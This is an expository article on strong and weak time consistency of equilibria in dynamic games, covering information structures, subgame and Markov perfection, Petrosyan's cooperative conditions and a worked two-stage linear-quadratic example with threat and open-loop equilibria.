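# Strong time consistency: equilibria that remain optimal from every state of a dynamic game

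## Games that unfold through a state

Only some equilibria of dynamic games are strongly time consistent. In a dynamic game, several players act over a number of stages, and their early actions change the situation they face later. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a strongly time consistent equilibrium, this remains true at every stage of the game, whatever has happened before.

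The last condition matters because play may not go as planned. Suppose the players settle on equilibrium strategies before the first stage and start to follow them, but then one of them makes a mistake, or an outside shock hits, and the game reaches a state nobody expected. Each player's strategy was a best reply to the others on the path they expected the game to take. In some equilibria it is still a best reply from the new state, but in others a player would do better by switching to a different strategy. The other players can work this out too, and may then lose their reason to keep to their own strategies.

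The subject lies between game theory and control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, a plenary lecture in Istanbul in July, traces the study of dynamic games with partly conflicting interests to three papers from around 1970. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, credits a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott with bringing the worry about plans that do not last into economics. Hungerländer takes the distinction between weak and strong time consistency from a 1989 paper by Başar.

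### Players, stages and state

Basar and Cruz (1981), in *Concepts and Methods in Multi-Person Coordination and Control*, give two examples of situations the theory covers. In one, chemical plants along a river discharge untreated waste, and a municipality uses subsidies or penalties to keep the pollution below limits that tighten over the years. In the other, two nations build up their armaments. Each decides how fast to raise or cut its own level, considering the other's arsenal and what its own economy can support.

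Both have the same skeleton. There is a list of players, a number of stages, and for each player at each stage a set of permitted actions. There is also a state: the variables that, together with future actions, determine how the game continues and what the rest of it costs each player. A state equation turns the present state and the present actions into the next state. With two players whose actions are u and v, it has the form

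x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, v_k),

where k counts the stages.

In the river example, the concentration of waste in the water may not be enough to serve as the state. If part of the waste sinks into the sediment and leaches out years later, two rivers with equal concentrations today can have different futures, so the state must also include the waste in the sediment. When the next value of a variable depends on its last two values, the usual remedy, which Başar mentions, is to treat the pair of values as the state.

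Economists reach much the same idea by starting from the players' decisions. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (2001) defines the relevant past as whatever still affects payoffs. It divides all possible histories of the game into the fewest groups such that, if the other players act alike after every history in a group, each player faces the same decision problem after every history in that group. Differences between histories in the same group are treated as irrelevant.

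A player's total cost is usually the sum of the costs at each stage, which depend on the state and the actions taken. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a final cost for the state in which the game ends. Because costs are added, those already incurred raise the total by the same amount under every remaining option, so they cannot change which option is cheapest. If a plant instead had to pay for the worst pollution level ever recorded, an old record would affect what it pays for new waste, and the record would have to become part of the state.

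### A game with two stages

One small game is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. The state is a single number, which starts at x0 = 7 and moves in two steps:

x1 = x0 + u0 + v0

x2 = x1 + u1

Player 1 chooses u0 in the first stage and u1 in the second. Player 2 chooses v0 in the first stage, at the same time as player 1 chooses u0, and then has no further move. An action can be any number, positive or negative. Each player wants to make a cost as small as possible:

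Player 1's cost: x2² + u1² + u0²

Player 2's cost: x2² + v0²

Both players want the state to end near zero, and both dislike effort. Each counts only their own effort, though, so each would rather have the other move the state toward zero. The middle state x1 matters only because the second stage starts from it.

Because effort is squared, player 1 has a reason to spread it out: two pushes of 2 add 8 to player 1's cost, while one push of 4 adds 16. If neither player acts, the state stays at 7 and each player's cost is 49. Suppose instead that u0 = −3, v0 = −1 and u1 = −3. The state goes from 7 to 3 to 0, player 1's cost is 9 + 9 = 18, and player 2's cost is 1. These actions are arbitrary and are not a solution of the game, since player 1 could lower its cost to 14 by reducing the second push from 3 to 2, which would leave the state at 1.

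The rules come from Başar's plenary, where player 2's cost also includes the term β times u1²; the version above sets β to zero. Başar calls the game "perhaps the simplest" linear-quadratic, nonzero-sum game. Linear-quadratic means the state equation is linear and the costs are quadratic, and nonzero-sum means one player's loss need not be the other's gain.

Three publications in 1971 claimed that games of this type admit only equilibrium strategies that are linear in the state. In *A Counterexample in Linear-Quadratic Games* (1974), Başar used the two-stage game to show that nonlinear equilibrium strategies also exist, and that at least one player may do better under them. The game has uncountably many equilibria, only one of which is strongly time consistent.

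### What the players know

The game can have so many equilibria because of what player 1 knows in the second stage. A strategy specifies what a player does at each stage given what the player knows at that point, so changing the information changes the available strategies. Three information patterns matter most.

| What a player knows when acting | Strategies it allows | Player 1's second action |
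|---|---|---|
| The initial state only | Open-loop: a list of actions fixed at the start | u1 depends on x0 |
| The current state only | Feedback: a rule that chooses each action from the current state and the stage | u1 depends on x1 |
| All states so far | Closed-loop with memory: a rule that may also use earlier states | u1 depends on x0 and x1 |

The three patterns coincide in the first stage because x0 is the only state so far. Player 2 therefore has the same choices under all of them. The third pattern gives player 1 the most choices. A strategy with memory can make u1 depend on x0, even though x0 has no effect on any player's remaining costs once x1 is known.

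A nation that sets its armaments by the present size of its rival's arsenal follows a feedback strategy. According to Basar and Cruz, a nation will also weigh how its rival has responded to armament policies in the past, which gives it a strategy with memory.

*How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) models the climate policies of different regions as a dynamic game. Players with open-loop information plan every decision at time zero from the initial state, while players with feedback information know the current state at every step.

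Usage varies. Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games*, use "closed-loop" for strategies that depend only on the current state and time, which are listed in the table as feedback strategies. Economists tend to call these Markov strategies. Hungerländer also lists a pattern in which players know the initial and current states but none in between (in a two-stage game, this is the same as knowing all states so far), and one in which they see only measurements of the state. S K and colleagues study mixed cases, in which each player observes only some of the others.

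An open-loop player commits to a list of actions, while a feedback player commits to a rule for choosing an action in each state. The difference hardly matters when a single decision-maker controls a system without random shocks. The chosen actions then determine every later state, so the best list and the best rule produce the same course.

With two players the equivalence no longer holds, as the sample play above shows. Player 1's choice of u1 = −3 may be an entry in a fixed list, or it may come from the feedback rule u1 = −x1, which cancels whatever is left. The two are indistinguishable as long as player 2 chooses v0 = −1. If player 2 does nothing instead, x1 comes out at 4. Under the fixed list, the state then ends at 1. Player 2 saves an effort cost of 1 but incurs a cost of 1 for the final state, so there is no gain. Under the rule, player 1 pushes by 4 and the state ends at 0. Player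 2 then has no cost and so gains by doing nothing, while player 1's cost rises from 18 to 25.

Cohen and Jian point out that when one player departs from the plan, the others do not re-evaluate their actions in an open-loop game, but under feedback strategies they react through the state. The gap between the open-loop and feedback equilibria depends on how strongly the costs link the players. Cohen and Jian study a game with random noise in which N players each control their own state and affect one another only through costs. Their open-loop players may respond to the noise but not to a deviation. If no player's cost contains a term that mixes the states of different players, the two equilibria produce the same states and actions. If the costs differ from that case by an amount ε, the mean squared gap between the equilibria is at most a constant times N³ε², provided that the interaction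 is weak and N is large enough. If ε shrinks like 1/N², this bound shrinks like 1/N.

The two-stage game offers no such comfort. There are only two players, and both pay for the same final state.

### Equilibrium and the states it does not reach

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write γ1 and γ2 for the strategies of the two players, L1 and L2 for their costs, and a star for the equilibrium. The definition then asks for two inequalities:

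L1(γ1\*, γ2\*) ≤ L1(γ1, γ2\*) for every strategy γ1 that player 1 could use

L2(γ1\*, γ2\*) ≤ L2(γ1\*, γ2) for every strategy γ2 that player 2 could use

The sample play fails the first of these, since player 1 could reduce its cost from 18 to 14. Basar and Cruz recommend the concept when nobody can enforce cooperation, because it "safeguards against cheating by a single" decision-maker. It does not protect against two players deviating together.

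A less obvious limit is that both inequalities compare total costs from the start of the game. If everyone follows the equilibrium and nothing disturbs it, the game passes through one sequence of states, called the equilibrium path. Any other possible state is an off-path state. For example, suppose the equilibrium strategies lead from 7 to 5 in the first stage. Then x1 = 5 is on the path and x1 = 6 is off it.

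A strategy that depends on the state must still prescribe an action at state 6. The player who would take that action never expects to reach that state, so the cost of the action is not included in that player's equilibrium cost. But the other player can take the action into account when deciding whether to deviate. Player 1 can therefore deter player 2 with a response that player 1 would regret having to make, and both inequalities can still hold.

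To judge such a response, we have to look at what remains of the game after the unexpected has happened. Game theorists do this with subgames. A subgame starts at a single point that the player about to move can distinguish from every other, and it contains everything that can follow. If player 1 remembers u0 and sees x1, a subgame of the two-stage game starts after each pair of first actions. For example, one starts after u0 = −3 and v0 = −1, and another after u0 = −1 and v0 = −3. A set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame is subgame perfect. With open-loop information, player 1 has not seen what player 2 did, so no subgame starts in the second stage and subgame perfection adds no requirement there.

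Control theorists more often work with the truncated game, the part of the game that remains from a given stage and state onwards. The two pairs of actions just mentioned both bring the state to 3, so they lead to the same truncated game. The players have incurred different costs on the way, but they can no longer change those costs. Formally, one keeps the part of each strategy that covers the remaining stages and restarts the system from any state, including states the players did not intend to reach. In the truncated game from x1 = 6, player 1 chooses u1 to minimize (6 + u1)² + u1². Player 2 has no decision left but still incurs a cost of (6 + u1)².

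The cost-to-go measures how well strategies perform in a truncated game. It is the cost that a player will bear from a given stage and state to the end if the players follow their strategies. Under the earlier rule u1 = −x1, player 1 brings the state from x1 = 6 to zero, at a cost-to-go of 36 for player 1 and zero for player 2. Choosing u1 = −3 instead would leave the state at 3 at the end and cost player 1 only 9 + 9 = 18. So if player 1 had adopted the rule and then found the state at 6, sticking to it would cost twice as much as switching to u1 = −3.

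## What weak and strong time consistency require

An equilibrium is weakly time consistent if the rest of it still solves the truncated game when the players have followed the equilibrium so far. It is strongly time consistent if this holds whatever the players have done so far.

To put this in symbols, let the stages run from 0 to T, so that T = 1 in the two-stage game. Write γ\* for the equilibrium strategies of all the players together, and γ\*[s,T] for the part that covers stages s to T. Write β for any strategies the players may have used before stage s, and D_s(β) for the truncated game they then face. The definitions are:

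Weakly time consistent: γ\*[s,T] solves D_s(γ\*) for every stage s

Strongly time consistent: γ\*[s,T] solves D_s(β) for every stage s and every permissible β

The definitions come from Başar's 1989 paper, as restated by Hungerländer. The notation simplifies that of *On the Volatility of Optimal Control Policies* (Mohan, Mannor and Kizilkale, 2020). *Weak and Strong Time Consistency* (Correa, 2012) proves the main theorems about the two properties, which come from a textbook by Başar and Geert Jan Olsder.

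Past strategies β are permissible if the rules of the game allow them. They may be foolish or spiteful, and several players may have left the equilibrium at once, a case the Nash inequalities do not cover. States that no permitted actions can produce do not count. If both first actions in the two-stage game had to lie between −3 and 3, x1 could only fall between 1 and 13, and player 1's plan for x1 = 20 would not matter.

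In the two-stage game, actions can be any number. Nothing comes before stage 0, so at that stage both definitions only require γ\* to be a Nash equilibrium. At stage 1 only player 1 has a decision left, and the remaining cost, (x1 + u1)² + u1², is smallest at u1 = −x1/2. If the equilibrium path passes through x1 = 4, weak time consistency requires player 1's strategy to prescribe −2 there but lets it prescribe anything at other states. Strong time consistency also requires it to prescribe −3 at x1 = 6, 1 at x1 = −2, and −x1/2 at every other x1, because player 2 can bring about any x1 by choosing v0.

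Every strongly time consistent equilibrium is also weakly time consistent, because γ\* is one of the permissible pasts. A solution that is not weakly time consistent is time inconsistent, meaning that at some stage, even if the players have followed the plan so far, the rest of it no longer solves the remaining game.

A Nash equilibrium cannot be time inconsistent if costs are additive, because a player who could lower their cost by switching strategy partway along the path could have planned that switch from the beginning. The definitions also apply to other kinds of solution, such as the Stackelberg solution, in which one player, the leader, announces a strategy and the others respond to it. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) credits Simaan and Cruz with observing in 1973 that such a solution may stop being a solution later in the game. *Deterministic Dynamic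 Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies a leader-follower equilibrium that avoids this. If the players solve the game again later, from the state the equilibrium has led them to, they find the same actions as before. The paper calls this time consistency weak because the new calculation always starts on the equilibrium path.

### Subgame perfection and Markov perfection

Game theorists had a closely related requirement, subgame perfection, long before 1989. Reinhard Selten introduced it in 1965 and returned to it in 1975. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* defines it as the requirement that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every history, or list of all actions taken so far.

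Histories play the same role here as the past strategies β in the definition of strong time consistency. Any past strategies produce some history, and any permitted history can result from past strategies, such as ones that list its actions in advance. So if the players observe the whole state, strong time consistency amounts to subgame perfection.

The equivalence fails if the players do not observe the state. With open-loop information, subgame perfection adds no requirement in the second stage, so any Nash equilibrium in which player 1 fixes u1 in advance is subgame perfect. Strong time consistency would require that fixed action to be best from every possible x1, but it can be best from only one. Strong time consistency therefore implies subgame perfection, as Mohan and colleagues note, but the converse holds only if players observe the state. For players who observe only part of the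 state, economists use another concept, sequential equilibrium.

When three or more players act on the same state, a player who sees the state change may not be able to work out what each of the others did. Suppose a third player's action w0 is added to x1, and player 1 chooses u0 = −2 and sees the state move from 7 to 4. Player 1 can infer only that the other two actions sum to −1, so strictly speaking, no subgame starts here. Control theorists usually ignore this and treat every stage and state as the start of a subgame.

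Weak time consistency does not imply subgame perfection, even with full observation. Mohan and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Fershtman for a demonstration. The two-stage game shows why. If the path runs through x1 = 4, the weak test does not cover what player 1 would do at x1 = 6.

A feedback Nash equilibrium, also called a Markov perfect equilibrium, must be subgame perfect and consist of feedback strategies, whereas subgame perfection alone allows players to use their memory.

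Consider two drivers who meet on a narrow road on Monday and again on Tuesday. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Suppose they keep left on Monday, and on Tuesday they keep left if both did so on Monday and right otherwise. Whatever happened on Monday, neither driver gains on Tuesday by choosing the other side alone. The equilibrium is subgame perfect and strongly time consistent. It is not Markov perfect, because the drivers' choice of side on Tuesday depends on Monday's events, which have no effect on Tuesday's payoffs. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, they would keep to the same side on Tuesday whatever happened on Monday. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* connects this condition with the principle that "bygones are bygones".

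Memory matters in this example because Tuesday's game has two equilibria, and players can choose between them based on what happened earlier. This choice also lets them punish past behavior without making empty threats. Players have no such choice in the last stage of the two-stage game, because player 1 has exactly one best action from each x1.

Mohan and colleagues use these relations to classify an equilibrium in a model of an electricity market with one producer and one consumer. Each adjusts its bids by a linear rule. The equilibrium is strongly time consistent, so it is subgame perfect. It is also Markov perfect because the rules depend only on the current state.

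The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in a passage quoted in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, questions whether people should ignore the past in this way. He imagines a bargainer whose strategy is always to demand half of the surplus, but who has in fact demanded 60% seventeen times in a row. If the strategies ignore history, the other side must still expect a demand of 50% next time. Rubinstein thinks this removes much of the reason for modeling sequential play, which is to study how behavior and beliefs change with experience.

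Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who wrote the paper, sympathize with Rubinstein's objection but do not accept it as a criticism of Markov strategies. They think Rubinstein is describing a game in which the players are unsure of each other's preferences, which calls for a different equilibrium concept, one where players revise their beliefs as they watch each other act. This answers the formal objection, but strong time consistency also assumes that after any deviation, however often repeated, everyone expects the others to follow the equilibrium from then on. Anyone who relies on it still has to consider whether players would expect that in practice.

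### Differences in terminology

Some texts use other names for these properties. Buratto (2023), in *Time consistency and Stackelberg games*, a set of lecture slides based on a textbook by Dockner and colleagues, uses "time consistent" for the weak property and "subgame perfect" for the strong one. This makes sense if the players observe the whole state, because the strong property then already has an established name and "time consistent" is free for the weak one. But a result described as time consistent may not cover off-path states, so readers need to check which property the author means.

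The slides also state that any Markovian Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a Markovian Nash equilibrium, as an example from the same slides shows. Each of N players chooses a rate of change u_i, and the state starts at 0 and changes at the sum of these rates. Each player's cost is the integral of their squared rate over time, plus the square of the final state. If every player chooses a rate of zero throughout, every cost is zero, the lowest possible.

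Now suppose every player adopts the rule u_i = x, which pushes the state further from zero whenever it is not at zero. As long as x = 0, the players do nothing, so the state stays at zero and no player has a reason to change strategy. The rules depend only on the current state, and they form a Nash equilibrium from the initial state.

From any other state, the rule performs very badly. With the state at 1 and one unit of time left, each of the two players incurs a cost of about 68 if both follow the rule. A player who does nothing while the other follows it incurs a cost of about 7.4. Buratto also derives a subgame perfect equilibrium for this game, in which both players push the state back toward zero and each incurs a cost of 0.25 from the same position.

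The statement is false if a Markovian equilibrium only has to be a Nash equilibrium from one given initial state, because the rule u_i = x then qualifies. It is true by definition if a Markovian equilibrium has to be an equilibrium from every time and state. Economists generally use "Markov perfect equilibrium" in this second sense. For example, *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) requires each player's rule to be a best response in all states.

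"Strong equilibrium" is a different concept from strong time consistency. In continuous-time control, it describes a plan from which a decision-maker with changing preferences cannot gain by deviating for a short time. He and Jiang (2021) explain in *On the Equilibrium Strategies for Time-Inconsistent Problems in Continuous Time* that the concept was proposed because people may still want to deviate from a "weak equilibrium".

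### Petrosyan's condition for sharing a gain

A separate literature uses "strong time consistency" for a property of agreements. In *Time-consistency*, Leon Petrosyan (2015) studies cooperating players who choose actions that maximize their total payoff and must then divide it. As the game proceeds along this cooperative path, they could renegotiate how to divide the remaining payoff. *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2001) lists other names for research on whether such agreements hold, including dynamic stability and agreeability.

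Cooperative game theory offers various criteria for an acceptable division. A simple one is that each player gets at least what that player could secure alone. Petrosyan combines the chosen criterion with a payment schedule, which he calls an imputation distribution procedure. The schedule sets how much each player receives at each moment, and the payments to each player must add up to that player's agreed share.

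Write a for the agreed division and p(t) for what the players have received by time t. Let C(0) be the set of acceptable divisions at the start, and C(t) the set of acceptable divisions of what remains at time t on the cooperative path. The two conditions are then:

Time consistent: a − p(t) belongs to C(t) at every time t

Strongly time consistent: p(t) + c belongs to C(0) for every c in C(t), at every time t

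Weak time consistency requires that what the players are still owed is always an acceptable division of the payoff from the remaining game. Strong time consistency requires that if the players switch midway to any other acceptable division of that payoff, the total each has received by the end is still acceptable in the game as a whole. *Strongly Time-Consistent Solutions in Cooperative Dynamic Games* (2020) warns that without strong time consistency, players may make a switch that looks optimal at the time and end up with a result that is not optimal overall.

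Petrosyan's lecture illustrates the payment schedule with four players who move in turn. Each can end the game and take 5, leaving the others with nothing. If nobody does, each gets 3, which gives the largest total, 12, but a player who can take 5 will not be satisfied with 3.

A two-player version shows the difference between the conditions. The player who ends the game takes 4, and each player gets 3 if neither ends it. At the start, player 1 can secure 4 and player 2 can secure nothing, so an acceptable division of the total of 6 gives player 1 between 4 and 6. Suppose they agree that player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 1. Once player 1 has let the game continue, player 2 can secure 4, and an acceptable division gives player 1 between 0 and 2. Without an earlier payment, player 1 would therefore do better to end the game and take 4.

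Suppose that, under the schedule, player 2 pays 3 as soon as player 1 continues. Player 1 is still owed 2, which is acceptable in the remaining game, so the agreement is time consistent. But the players might now switch to another acceptable division that gives player 1 nothing further. Player 1 would then finish with 3, less than the 4 they could have had by ending the game at once. If the payment is 4 instead, player 1 finishes with between 4 and 6 whichever acceptable division they switch to, which meets the strong condition. Player 1 then hands back 2 when player 2 lets the game continue, and each player collects 3, which produces the agreed shares.

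The strong condition can also fail where there is nothing to pay out. Petrosyan gives the example of steering a point toward three targets at once, where a final position is optimal if no other reachable position is closer to one target without being further from another. A boat, for example, might have a fixed top speed, a fixed time to travel, and three harbors out of reach. The positions it can reach form a disc, and the optimal ones lie on the edge facing the harbors. The boat heads straight for one of these. Halfway there, the positions still within reach form a smaller disc, which touches the edge of the original one only at the chosen destination. That destination is still optimal, but if the crew switches to any other position that is now optimal, the boat will end up inside the original disc, at a point that was not optimal when it set out. Petrosyan classifies this solution as time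 consistent but not strongly so.

In continuous time, with payoffs discounted at a fixed rate, a time-consistent schedule gives each player, at each moment, interest on their remaining share plus the rate at which that share is falling. Wu, Tur and Ye (2025), in *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players*, calculate this schedule for three neighbors who pollute a common environment, one of whom does not care about the accumulated pollution. They accept only divisions that give each player at least what that player would get by leaving while the other two keep cooperating. Ovanes Petrosian (2018), in *About the Looking Forward Approach in Cooperative Differential Games with Transferable Utility*, applies the strong condition to players who learn about the game in steps, and requires it to hold only when new information arrives.

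All these conditions examine the game along the cooperative path, where the division of the remaining payoff may change but the state is always the one the players intended. Strong time consistency in Başar's sense requires the players' strategies to remain best replies even from states they never meant to reach. An agreement can satisfy Petrosyan's condition without specifying what the players should do if a mistake takes them off the cooperative path.

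## How to test an equilibrium

To test an equilibrium for strong time consistency, we restart the game partway through and check whether any player would do better by deviating from their strategy. The strategies are already given, so we only have to check whether each action they prescribe is the player's best one available at that point.

### The procedure

1. Write each player's strategy as a rule that covers every state, and compute the path from the initial state.
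2. Restart the game at each later stage from the state on the path. Taking one player at a time, look for a cheaper action at that stage alone. Assume that the other players keep to their strategies and that this player returns to the plan at the next stage.
3. Do the same from states off the path.

Take player 1 at stage k in state x, where player 2's strategy prescribes v\*. Let g_k be player 1's cost for that stage. Let V_{k+1}(y) be player 1's cost-to-go from state y at the next stage if both players follow the strategies under test. The action that player 1's strategy prescribes must then minimize

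g_k(x, u, v\*) + V_{k+1}(f_k(x, u, v\*))

over all permitted actions u.

A Nash equilibrium with additive costs always passes step 2, because it cannot be time inconsistent. A failure there means that someone has made an arithmetic mistake or that the solution is of another type, such as a Stackelberg solution. Step 3 decides the matter. One bad state is enough to fail the equilibrium, but a pass requires every state to be checked, so it is best to leave the state as a letter. In the second stage of the two-stage game, player 1's remaining cost can be rewritten as

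(x1 + u1)² + u1² = x1²/2 + 2(u1 + x1/2)².

Player 1 cannot avoid the first term on the right. The second term is the penalty for choosing anything other than u1 = −x1/2, and it equals twice the square of the error. The penalty is 2 for an error of 1 and 18 for an error of 3.

### Why single-stage changes are enough

In a game with finitely many stages, testing changes one stage at a time is enough. If a player can gain by changing their strategy at several stages, they can also gain by changing it at just one, perhaps from a different state. This is true even when a change at stage 3 helps only in combination with another at stage 7.

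Suppose that from some state, player 1 can beat the plan with a new strategy that changes actions at several stages. From the last stage at which the two differ, the new strategy is the plan with a change at that stage only. If that change lowers player 1's cost from some state, it is a profitable single-stage change. If it does not, player 1 can restore the original actions at that stage without raising the cost. The new strategy then still beats the plan but differs from it at one stage fewer, and the same argument applies to the last remaining difference. The differences cannot all disappear, because the new strategy would then be the plan itself and could not beat it, so some single-stage change must lower player 1's cost.

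The lecture notes *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) give a shorter version for games in which players move one at a time. The argument starts with a profitable change of strategy that alters as few actions as possible. Its last alteration must be profitable by itself, since otherwise the player could drop it and still have a profitable change with fewer alterations. *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) proves the result for games with simultaneous moves and infinitely many possible actions, such as the two-stage game, by restoring the original actions stage by stage.

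A player has 3⁵⁰ feedback strategies, or about 7 × 10²³, in a game with ten stages, five possible states at each stage and three actions in each state. The single-stage test requires only 100 comparisons per player, two for each of the 50 combinations of stage and state.

The shortcut works only if the test covers every state. Suppose a player can pay 1 to open a door and, once inside, can pick up a prize worth 3. The player's strategy is to leave the door shut, and to leave the prize alone if the door is open. Judged from the start, neither change helps by itself. Opening the door costs 1 and brings nothing, and deciding to pick up the prize has no effect while the door stays shut. Making both changes gains 2. Checking the off-path state where the door is open reveals the problem, because picking up the prize there gains 3. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) uses the name "very weak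 Nash equilibrium" for strategies that withstand only changes to a single action, judged from the start of the game.

The proof also relies on the game having a last stage. *More On Extensive Form Games*, a set of lecture slides that traces the principle to work by Blackwell in 1965, gives a one-player game in which the principle fails. The player chooses a or b at every stage, forever, and receives 1 for choosing a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b yields 0, and changing a single choice doesn't help, but always choosing a yields 1. Manea's theorem excludes such games by requiring that events in the distant future have little effect on payoffs.

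The step where player 1 restores the original actions "without losing anything" relies on one more assumption. If a change leaves player 1 no worse off as judged at stage 7, it must also leave player 1 no worse off as judged at stage 3. *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026) therefore limits the equivalence to players with dynamically consistent preferences. Players who add up costs in the same way at every stage meet this condition.

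### The open-loop equilibrium

In an open-loop equilibrium of the two-stage game, both players fix their actions at the start. Player 1's cost is the sum of the squares of x2, −u1 and −u0. The state equations make these three numbers add up to 7 + v0, whatever player 1 does. When numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are equal, so player 1 wants −u0 = −u1 = x2. Similarly, player 2's cost is the sum of the squares of x2 and −v0, which add up to 7 + u0 + u1, so player 2 wants −v0 = x2.

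All four numbers are therefore equal, and since they add up to 7, each is 1.75:

u0 = u1 = v0 = −1.75

The state goes from 7 to 3.5 to 1.75. Player 1's cost is 3 × 1.75², or about 9.19, and player 2's is 2 × 1.75², or about 6.13.

This remains a Nash equilibrium if player 1 can observe x1. Player 2 moves only once, and v0 does not respond to player 1's actions. With v0 fixed, any rule player 1 adopts leads to some pair of actions, and player 1 has already chosen the best pair.

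If the game restarts at the second stage on the equilibrium path, x1 = 3.5 and player 1's best action is −3.5/2 = −1.75, as planned, so the open-loop equilibrium is weakly time consistent. If player 2 instead pushes by only 0.25 in the first stage, x1 = 5. The plan still prescribes −1.75, which leaves the state at 3.25 and gives player 1 a remaining cost of 10.5625 + 3.0625 = 13.625. Choosing −2.5 would reduce that cost to 12.5, so the equilibrium is not strongly time consistent.

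At any state x1, the fixed action differs from the best one by half the distance between x1 and 3.5, which adds a penalty of (x1 − 3.5)²/2 to player 1's cost. The penalty is zero only on the path, where x1 = 3.5, but it is small nearby. At x1 = 3.6, for example, it is just 0.005.

### The threat equilibrium

Other Nash equilibria fail the test much more dramatically. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, two people have two apples. The first proposes how to divide them, and the second accepts or rejects. If the second person rejects the offer, neither gets an apple. Suppose the second person's strategy is to reject anything less than both apples. The first person then gets nothing whatever they propose, so they may as well offer both. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it fails the test at an offer of one apple each, because the second person would reject the offer and get nothing instead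 of one apple.

Player 1 can make a similar threat in the two-stage game by adopting the rule

u1 = 3x1 − x0.

With x0 = 7, the equilibrium actions are u0 = −1 and v0 = −4, which bring the state to x1 = 2. There the rule gives u1 = −1, so the state ends at 1. Player 1's cost is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and player 2's is 1 + 16 = 17.

To verify that this is a Nash equilibrium, we start with player 1. Given v0 = −4, the numbers x2, −u1 and −u0 must add up to 3. The sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1, so no strategy can bring player 1's cost below 3.

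Player 2 faces u0 = −1 and the rule u1 = 3x1 − 7. The middle state is then x1 = 6 + v0, and the final state is x2 = 4x1 − 7 = 17 + 4v0. Player 2's cost is

(17 + 4v0)² + v0² = 17(v0 + 4)² + 17,

which is smallest at v0 = −4. So neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

Player 2 pushes so hard because the rule multiplies every shortfall by four. If player 2 pushes by 2 instead of 4, x1 is 4 instead of 2. Player 1 then pushes the state up by 5, to 9, and player 2's cost is 81 + 4 = 85.

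If the game restarts at x1 = 4, carrying out the threat gives player 1 a cost of 81 + 25 = 106 from there on, while u1 = −2 gives a cost of 4 + 4 = 8. The threat equilibrium therefore fails the strong test. If player 2 expects player 1 to give in and choose −2, player 2 also has a reason to choose the smaller push, since the state then ends at 2 and player 2's cost is 4 + 4 = 8 rather than 17.

Osborne and Rubinstein suggest interpreting the off-path part of a player's strategy as the other players' beliefs about what that player would do after deviating from the plan. On this reading, player 2 incurs a cost of 17 because of a belief about player 1 that player 2 never tests. The threat benefits player 1 as long as player 2 holds this belief, because it reduces player 1's cost from 9.19 in the open-loop equilibrium to 3.

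### Why there are uncountably many equilibria

Nothing is special about the number 3 in the threat. Let s be the slope of player 1's rule, meaning the amount by which u1 changes when x1 rises by 1, and let m be the final state on the equilibrium path. Player 1's best reply to a fixed v0 always has u0 = u1 = −m, so the middle state on the path is 2m. A straight-line rule that prescribes the right action there is

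u1 = −m + s(x1 − 2m).

If player 2 changes v0 by a small amount, the final state changes by 1 + s times as much. Player 2's best reply is therefore v0 = −(1 + s)m. Substituting the first-stage actions into x1 = 7 + u0 + v0 gives 2m = 7 − m − (1 + s)m, and hence

m = 7/(4 + s).

Every slope except −4 thus gives a Nash equilibrium. Player 1's cost is 3m² and player 2's is (1 + (1 + s)²)m².

| Slope s | u0 | v0 | x1 | Final state | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
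|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −7 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 147 | 245 |
| −1 | −2.33 | 0 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 16.33 | 5.44 |
| 0 (open-loop) | −1.75 | −1.75 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 9.19 | 6.13 |
| 3 (threat) | −1 | −4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −5.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 30.5 |

With slope −1, player 1 steers the state to 2.33 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 does nothing. As the slope grows, player 1's cost approaches zero and player 2's approaches 49. In the equilibrium with slope −3, player 2 pushes the state away from zero because, under player 1's rule, any smaller push would lead to an even higher cost. Both players' costs are then far above the 49 each would incur if neither acted.

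All these equilibria exist because the Nash inequalities fix player 1's action only at the state on the path and leave the slope of player 1's rule free. The slope affects player 2's incentive to push, so each slope produces a different path. The strong test requires u1 = −x1/2 at every state, which fixes the slope at −1/2 and leaves only one equilibrium.

The rule does not have to be a straight line either. The equilibria in Başar's plenary, which go back to the 1974 counterexample, use

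u1 = −x1/2 + p(x1² − y²),

where y is the middle state on the path and p is a number that can vary. The added term is zero on the path, so player 1 pays nothing for it there, but it changes the slope. With x0 = 7 and p = 7/8, the slope at x1 = 2 is again 3, and both players act exactly as in the threat equilibrium. Off the path the two rules differ. At x1 = 4 the curved one prescribes 8.5 and costs player 1 228.5, where 8 is possible. Setting p to zero gives the strongly time consistent equilibrium.

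In 1974 Başar concluded that linear-quadratic games of this type generally have uncountably many equilibria, linear and nonlinear, if at least one player remembers past states. He called this "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results". Anyone who had treated one computed equilibrium as the answer had picked it, often without noticing, from many with very different costs.

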